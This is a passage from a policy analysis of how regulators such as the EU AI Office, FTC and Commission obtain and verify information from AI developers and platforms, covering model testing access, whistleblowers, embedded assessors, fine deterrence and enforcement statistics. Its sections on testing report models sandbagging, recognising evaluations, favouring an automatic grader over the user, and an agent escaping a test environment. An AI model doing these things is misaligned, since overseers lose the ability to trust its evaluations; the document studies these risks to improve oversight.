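The main objection to broad powers is that officials can hurt a company just by using them. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker describes two other organisations that received FTC demands on the same day as Media Matters. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, gave the agency more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions before it sued. The FTC asked the Global Disinformation Index, a British group, for 29 categories of documents going back to its founding. It dropped both demands in April 2026, after 11 months. At Media Matters, staff had avoided certain stories and partner groups had stopped calling, although no court ever ordered the organisation to produce any documents.

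Leaks can do damage even when officials request information in good faith. Meta's dispute with the Commission began with a leak of internal Facebook documents, which an American app developer had obtained in a lawsuit and a Californian court had sealed. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee compelled the developer to hand them over while he was in London, and then published extracts. After *The Washington Post* published the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that starting with a leak did not help to build trust.

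Defenders of these powers point to safeguards, and the cases give some idea of how well they work. A duty to state reasons gives judges something to check, and its absence helped Media Matters persuade them. Court review before any penalty, as in the United States, protects a company better than the EU's approach of fining first, but *First Choice* acknowledges that a demand can do harm before any judge sees it. Confidentiality rules punish or deter careless officials, but cannot make a published document secret again.

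That last weakness is most serious for model weights. The data room in the Meta case suggests a better arrangement, in which officials examine the material under supervision and take away only what they need. An AI company could offer to let testers work on the weights inside its own secure systems. Testers might reasonably object that the company could then watch them work. The Commission and industry had the same dispute over logging.

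## How can an overseer tell whether an answer is true and complete?

An overseer can check some answers by testing whether a model behaves as its developer says. It can check others, such as who knew about a fault and when, only against records and people outside the company's control. In late 2026 the EU's AI Office was still building its capacity for both kinds of check, and the outside assessors with the deepest access to AI companies had that access on terms the companies set. Heavy fines for false answers help, but a large developer has little to fear from them unless the overseer has a good chance of detecting the falsehood.

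### Taking the company's word

Under the AI Act, developers themselves describe their models, calculate their computing power, assess their risks and report their incidents. The AI Office therefore starts from documents written by the companies it is supposed to supervise. The open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 raised this problem. According to Uuk, the signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, for example about computing power and evaluation results.

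Computing power is the easier of the two to check, and it matters because the AI Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If each of its chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need 26 days. An invoice for 10,000 chips over 60 days would cover about 2 × 10^25 operations. The developer might have an innocent explanation for the difference, such as failed runs, but it would have to give one. Article 91 applies only to the provider, so the AI Office would have to get the invoice from the developer. The developer could forge it, but that is a much more serious step than understating an estimate.

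It is harder to tell whether a list is complete, as when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every containment breach. The overseer can compare the list with incidents it has heard of elsewhere. In an invented example, the company lists 60 incidents, including six of the ten that the overseer already knows about from victims and researchers. If the list includes the same share of all incidents, the total is about 100, and 40 are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly. Here the estimate is probably too low, because a company has most reason to list the incidents that outsiders know about. The method also works only if the overseer doesn't reveal what it knows before the list arrives.

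### Testing the model

A company can word a document carefully, but it has less control over how a model responds to questions that someone else has chosen. What testers can learn depends on what the company gives them:

| What testers get | What they can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Obvious dangerous abilities, and ways around the safeguards | Rare behaviour; whether the model failed, refused or held back |
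| The model's visible reasoning | Refusals, or signs of a plan to deceive, in the steps before the answer | Anything that does not appear in the written reasoning |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | How well the safeguards work, unless testers also get the normal version |
| The weights | Hidden abilities that appear when testers examine, alter or retrain the model | What staff knew, and how earlier versions behaved |

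Testers can easily miss rare behaviour if they only query a model. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing none, and one who tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance. With millions of users, the same model would give such instructions every day. Some companies could also show testers the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Testers could then estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear.

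Outside evaluators seldom get that much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that most can only query the model, get little technical information, and have days rather than weeks to work. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. A week is usually enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

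Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers deeper access through a controlled interface, where they could examine and alter a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, look for ways to make remote testing secure for both evaluators and developers. Such arrangements reduce the risk of theft but do not settle the dispute over logging.

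METR's testing of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 is an early example of these limits. Uuk quotes METR's warning that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that the model could have deliberately underperformed. METR also lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that nobody could have detected sandbagging without access to the model's reasoning. This may be slightly too strong, because retraining a model on a few examples can also bring out an ability it does not normally show.

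METR's access has improved since then. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable in-house models along with the raw reasoning. For some of the remaining gaps, METR can rely only on the company's word. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

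### When a model does worse in a test

A low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Its safeguards may have made it refuse, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model.

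Training may make the problem worse. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that score well with an automatic grader. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which found that, as such training went on, models could increasingly favour what scored well with the grader over what the user had asked for. A model that does this seems well placed to notice signs that someone is grading it.

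A company could also cause the difference itself. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the road. No comparable case involving an AI developer is publicly known, but a developer could route an official tester's questions to a more cautious version of its model.

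A useful hidden test therefore has to look like ordinary use to both the company and the model. To hide the test from the company, the overseer needs accounts and payment details that nobody can trace to it, and it has to spread its questions out over time. The AI Office can already buy a developer's product under a cover identity. But only the company can provide access to an unreleased model, so the company will know about the test in advance. The overseer can then hide only the test's content, by having the logs switched off or by running the weights on its own computers. If it has the weights, it can also calculate a digital fingerprint of the file and check later whether the company released the same model.

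To keep a model from recognizing a test, an overseer needs realistic tasks that the developer has not seen, because published test questions can end up in training data. The overseer can also run an obvious test and a disguised test of the same ability. If the model does much better on the disguised one, the gap is itself a finding. A real internet connection makes a test environment more convincing, but it also gives an agent a way out of that environment, as several companies discovered in 2026.

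### Insiders and complainants

Someone who worked at a company may be able to say what its staff knew or which records they deleted, which no test can show. The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can attach documents and stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The inbox is particularly useful for checking whether a company's reply to a request is complete, because officials can ask the insider which records it should have included.

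Anonymity does not fully protect whistleblowers. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that legal protection from retaliation began only in August 2026, so users had to rely on secrecy for the first eight months. If only three engineers saw a document, an anonymous report may still reveal who sent it. Many potential witnesses work in California, where they would probably depend on American law.

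CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes two other AI Office channels, one for the public and one for companies that build on someone else's model. Neither is anonymous. The European Commission says members of the public must give their name, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. A company that builds on a model must send the Commission a signed form.

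Such a company depends on the developer it would be reporting, and Uuk warned that the developer could retaliate by degrading its access, charging it more or cutting it off. The Commission's page directs anyone who wants anonymity to the whistleblower tool, which might be open to the company's staff but not to the company itself.

### Experts and agencies

When an alert from the scientific panel leads the AI Office to test a model, Article 92 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) lets the Commission appoint panel members to run the tests. The experts who doubted a company's account could then check it themselves.

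The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing recent models. On 10 September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). He gave no test results. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the access to Anthropic's model took months to negotiate and did not cover the company's newest model. ENISA can now check some of the two developers' claims about their models' hacking abilities, but only for models they agreed to share.

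The European AI Office is also exploring embedded evaluations, in which testers work inside the developer. According to the European Commission, the Office has invited people with experience of risk evaluations to a workshop on the subject, and has separately consulted experts on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. Its powers over models do not let it enter a developer's premises, so it would need either the company's agreement or remote access equivalent to an employee's.

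### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies in autumn 2026. Apollo Research had argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors a month later: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms:

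| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal tools, on company equipment | Training, evaluations and in-house use, within agreed rules | A handful of models, at least one of them in-house only, with raw reasoning; selected internal evaluations |
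| What they can publish | Their findings, but Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, including the limits on their work | A report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about in-house models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that it has less access than an employee. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and will send the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

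METR's first results from Anthropic show how much the right to redact can matter. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could have helped other developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows. That is still better than taking Anthropic's word, since METR doesn't sell a model. Outside review can also correct a company's account. METR (2026) wrote that, after it examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected Anthropic to change the public version.

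A regulator may still be able to obtain evidence that is redacted from public reports. The AI Office could ask Anthropic and OpenAI for the unredacted reports and for every access request they refused. It knows these documents exist, and they bear directly on how a provider assesses risk. But companies might then show assessors less, which is also a risk with the FTC's inquiry into METR.

### When does a false answer pay?

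A company that is thinking of lying can weigh what it would gain against the likely punishment. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance that the overseer finds out and *F* the fine, a false answer pays unless

*p* × *F* > *G*.

A hypothetical company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion would gain €200 million by hiding a failed safety test, because it could then launch its model on time. The table shows how likely detection must be for the highest fine in each law to make hiding the test unprofitable on average.

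| Law | Highest fine | For this company | Chance of detection needed if it keeps the gain | Chance needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% | €1 billion | 20% | 17% |
| AI Act, models | 3% | €300 million | 67% | 40% |
| GDPR, failure to cooperate | 2% | €200 million | 100% | 50% |
| AI Act, products | 1% | €100 million | No chance is high enough | 67% |
| Digital Services Act | 1% | €100 million | No chance is high enough | 67% |

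The last column assumes that a company caught lying also loses what it gained, for example because the regulator takes the model off the market. Lying is then profitable only if *p* is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*). An overseer that discovers the lie before the launch can therefore take away the whole gain, in addition to any fine. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation would be very small compared with a gain of this size.

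These figures assume the maximum fine, which regulators rarely impose. If the Commission fined the company €30 million, a tenth of the maximum, even certain detection would not deter it unless it also lost its gain, and then the chance of detection would still have to exceed 87%.

Overseers can also raise *p* by combining checks. Suppose a model test has a 10% chance of exposing the lie, a whistleblower 15%, and a victim or another developer 10%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90), or about 31%. Adding an outside assessor with a 25% chance would raise this to 48%, which is enough for the AI Act's fine on model providers to deter the lie if the company also lost what it gained by lying. But the checks are not fully independent, because a company that limits what testers see can also limit what assessors see.

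The calculation also leaves out penalties that may matter more than a fine. Cruise lost far more from the suspension of its permits than from all its fines. British prosecutors can charge a named manager over a false answer to Ofcom, and an American executive who lies under oath risks prison. A manager who could be prosecuted may refuse to sign a false answer even if it would profit the company.

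Many wrong answers are unintentional. TikTok blamed a technical problem for its inaccurate figures. A company that miscounts its incidents by accident isn't weighing the benefit of lying against the risk of a fine. But the AI Act allows fines for negligence as well as intent, which gives providers a reason to check their answers before sending them.

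## How often do information requests lead to results?

Few information requests end in a fine, though most regulators publish too little to calculate the exact share. The best figures come from the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission sent roughly 180 requests to large platforms in 2024 and 2025, and by the end of July 2026 it had fined three companies. In publicly known AI cases, companies changed their conduct under pressure more often than regulators fined them.

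### The Digital Services Act

Most of the totals below come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), an annual account of what enforcing the DSA costs, and its 2026 edition. The rest come from a list of enforcement actions that the Commission last updated on 24 July 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | About 100 | More than 80 |
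| New formal proceedings | 9 | 4 |
| Preliminary findings of a breach | 1 | 7 |
| Binding commitments | 1 | 2 |
| Fines | 0 | 1 |
| Full-time staff, averaged over the year | About 81 | About 138 |
| Total cost | €50.1 million | €46.1 million |

That is about 14 requests for each new case, but the Commission often sends several requests in one case, many of them after it has opened proceedings, so counting services is more informative. On the list, 23 services had received at least one request, and 11 of them later faced formal proceedings. Booking.com became the twelfth in October 2026. All five Google services on the list had received requests, but none had faced proceedings.

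Even these totals are uncertain. The Commission counted 10 proceedings up to the end of 2024 and four more in 2025, which makes 14, but its 2026 report gives the total as 19. Neither report explains the difference.

The Commission sent fewer requests in 2025 although it had more staff, probably because officials were finishing cases they had already started. By June 2026 it had issued 13 preliminary findings and planned enforcement actions every month, according to Newman and Brandstätter (2026), in *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions*. The three fines took about two to three years from the first published request:

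| Company | First published request | Proceedings | Preliminary findings | Fine | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | October 2023 | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | 26 months |
| Temu | June 2024 | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | 23 months |
| AliExpress | November 2023 | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | 32 months |

The requests did contribute to at least one of these fines. The Commission based its AliExpress decision partly on the company's answers to the first two requests.

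Changes in conduct can come much faster. In April 2024 the Commission asked TikTok about an app that rewarded people for watching videos. Five days later the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, and two days after that TikTok suspended them itself. TikTok's promise to withdraw them for good became binding 110 days after the request. Within 85 days of a request, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by the groups they had joined, without the Commission opening proceedings.

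No court has yet overturned a finding that a company breached the DSA, although X's challenge to its fine is pending. Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat lost their challenges to being classed as very large platforms, and Zalando and Amazon have appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act: summary and links*). Meta and TikTok did win a case in 2025 about how the Commission set the fees platforms pay for their supervision.

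### Data protection, and regulators that publish no totals

Data-protection authorities publish many more figures, but they count cases and fines instead of information requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports that in 2025 the authorities registered 414 cross-border cases and began 1,299 procedures under the one-stop shop, of which 572 led to final decisions. That is 44%, though many of the other procedures may have been unfinished. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* gives 350 cases and 982 procedures for 2024.

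The authorities imposed 2,161 fines totalling €1.145 billion in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. An average would be misleading because national practice differs so much. PPC Land reports that France imposed 84 fines averaging €5.8 million, while Slovakia imposed 542 averaging under €900.

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites a calculation that Ireland's data protection authority dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. The calculation is by Max Schrems of the campaign group noyb, who has fought the authority in court for years. The same authority imposed the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023. Both can be true, since an authority can neglect thousands of complaints while pursuing a few very large cases.

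Sources disagree even on how much GDPR fines have totaled since 2018. The law firm DLA Piper puts the total at €7.1 billion, according to Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds*, while PPC Land counts about €4.2 billion.

The British regulators, the FTC and NHTSA do not appear to publish how many of their information requests lead to results. Individual cases give some idea of how long results take. The FTC's study of AI partnerships took 12 months. Its study of how retailers use personal data to set prices produced early findings in six months, but its study of social media and video streaming took from December 2020 to September 2024. NHTSA closed its first Waymo investigation after 14 months and two recalls. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA often missed its own deadlines for investigating defects.

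### The AI cases

The table covers the main AI cases. "Published" means that the authority released a substantive account of what it had found out.

| Authority and company | Published | Conduct changed before a finding | Formal finding | Fine | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | €15 million | Yes |
| Italy: DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Urgent ban | No | No |
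| France: Clearview, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | €25.2 million | No |
| UK data regulator: Clearview, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | £7.5 million | Yes, then revived |
| UK data regulator: Snap, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| Ireland: X's training data, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | – |
| European Commission: Bing, 2024 | No | None known | No | No | – |
| European Commission and Ofcom: Grok, 2025–26 | No | Partly | Pending | No | – |
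| Australia: X, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | A$610,500 | No |
| FTC: OpenAI, 2023 | No | None known | No | No | – |
| FTC: AI partnerships, 2024 | Yes | None known | No | No | – |
| FTC: companion chatbots, 2025 | No | Possibly | No | No | – |
| NHTSA: Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Consent order | $1.5 million | No |
| NHTSA: Waymo, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| AI Office: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | No | Not public | No | No | – |

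In seven of the 15 cases, the company at least partly changed its conduct before any finding. Five cases ended in a fine. Courts or tribunals annulled two of those fines, and an appeal tribunal has since revived one of the two.

The companies that changed were rarely under pressure from an information request alone. Italy had halted ChatGPT, Ireland had taken X to court, California had suspended Cruise's permits, and the British regulator had warned Snap that it might have to stop processing data. The table is therefore better evidence of what regulators achieve when they can interrupt a business than of what they achieve by requesting information alone.

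The Commission questioned eight services about generative AI in March 2024, but it did not open its first proceedings mainly about a generative AI product, Grok, until 22 months later. It had asked X about Grok four months before that, on 19 September 2025, including about antisemitic posts the chatbot had written, according to a Commission statement quoted in *DSA tracker #7*.

### Staff, budgets and audits

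The AI Office has far fewer staff per company than the DSA team. In 2025 the Commission had the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff supervising 24 platforms and search engines, or nearly six each. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies. The comparison is rough because the unit concentrates on the most capable models and other staff handle copyright.

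More people are coming. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even so, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A lack of money is part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the AI Office had €46.5 million in funding, while Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million. It also found that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to the institute in 2025. Under the DSA, platforms pay for their own supervision, and the Commission charged them €58.2 million in 2024. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers.

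A *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the AI Act (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In its 2020 report *European Commission needs to scale up antitrust and merger control*, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission generally used its competition powers well but had limited capacity to detect breaches on its own initiative or to check the accuracy of information from merging companies. Competition enforcement is the Commission's oldest and most experienced branch of this work, so a new office is unlikely to find these checks easier.

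Zenner and Koomen argue that more staff would not be enough, because the Commission also negotiates trade and security with the home governments of the companies it investigates. They report that it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after the United States threatened tariffs. Zenner has long worked for Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament and prominent critic of how the Commission enforces the AI Act, but the delays are still a reasonable cause for concern about the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

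### Do demands change what firms do?

No study appears to have measured the effect of information requests on AI companies. The closest parallel is the comment letter, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission questions a company about its financial filings. The agency publishes the letters and replies after its review ends, so researchers can count the outcomes. *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (Johnston and Petacchi, 2017) found that about 17% of the cases it studied led the company to amend a filing immediately. The agency chooses which companies to question, so the figure does not show how many would have corrected their filings anyway.

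California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for safety inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

Extra inspections may achieve little if they are not targeted. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with an environmental regulator in India that doubled its inspections at a random group of factories. Those factories complied only slightly more. The extra visits were random, and they found fewer of the worst polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. The economists estimate that inspections targeted by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This favours letting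 regulators choose whom to inspect, provided they know enough to identify likely violators.

Who pays the auditor also matters. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an earlier experiment there, the same four economists had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

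Under the DSA, platforms still hire and pay the auditors who check them each year, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. KPMG (2026) found that the share of fully positive audit opinions had risen from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative ones had fallen from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved or auditors may have become more lenient, and the percentages don't show which.

Publishing what a regulator finds seems to improve compliance in itself. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) estimated that larger water suppliers in Massachusetts committed 30–44% fewer breaches of drinking-water rules once they had to send customers reports on water quality. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, estimated that a single press release about serious safety violations at an American workplace improved compliance at other workplaces nearby as much as 210 inspections would have.

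These results may not carry over to AI. The researchers could count injuries and measure smoke without relying on the firm's own account, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI developer is. There are also too few leading developers for an experiment with hundreds of firms in each group. A press release about one developer might still influence the others, since they watch each other closely.

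### Why the record is hard to read

Most requests are secret. The Commission's list shows about 50 requests from 2024, counting each service separately, but only 11 of the more than 80 it sent in 2025. The September 2025 request to X about Grok is not listed. According to Agence Europe, in May 2026 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release X's report on its own risks, because officials had presumed that the report was confidential without examining it.

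Regulators also choose companies that they already suspect or that are in the news, which should raise the share of requests that lead to a finding. The AI Office may have lowered that share when it left some providers out of its August requests because it was already talking to them. A request can also be one of several causes of a change, as when Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats.

Breaches that information requests prevent are the hardest result to count, and even the breaches they stop may not show up in the number of fines. Suppose two regulators each send requests to 100 companies, 30 of which are breaking the law. Companies fear the first regulator, so 25 of the 30 stop when the request arrives, and the regulator fines the other five. Only five stop for the second regulator, which fines the other 25. The second regulator can report five times as many fines, although the first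 ended most of the breaches without a fine. Companies that behaved better because they expected a request would not appear in either regulator's figures.
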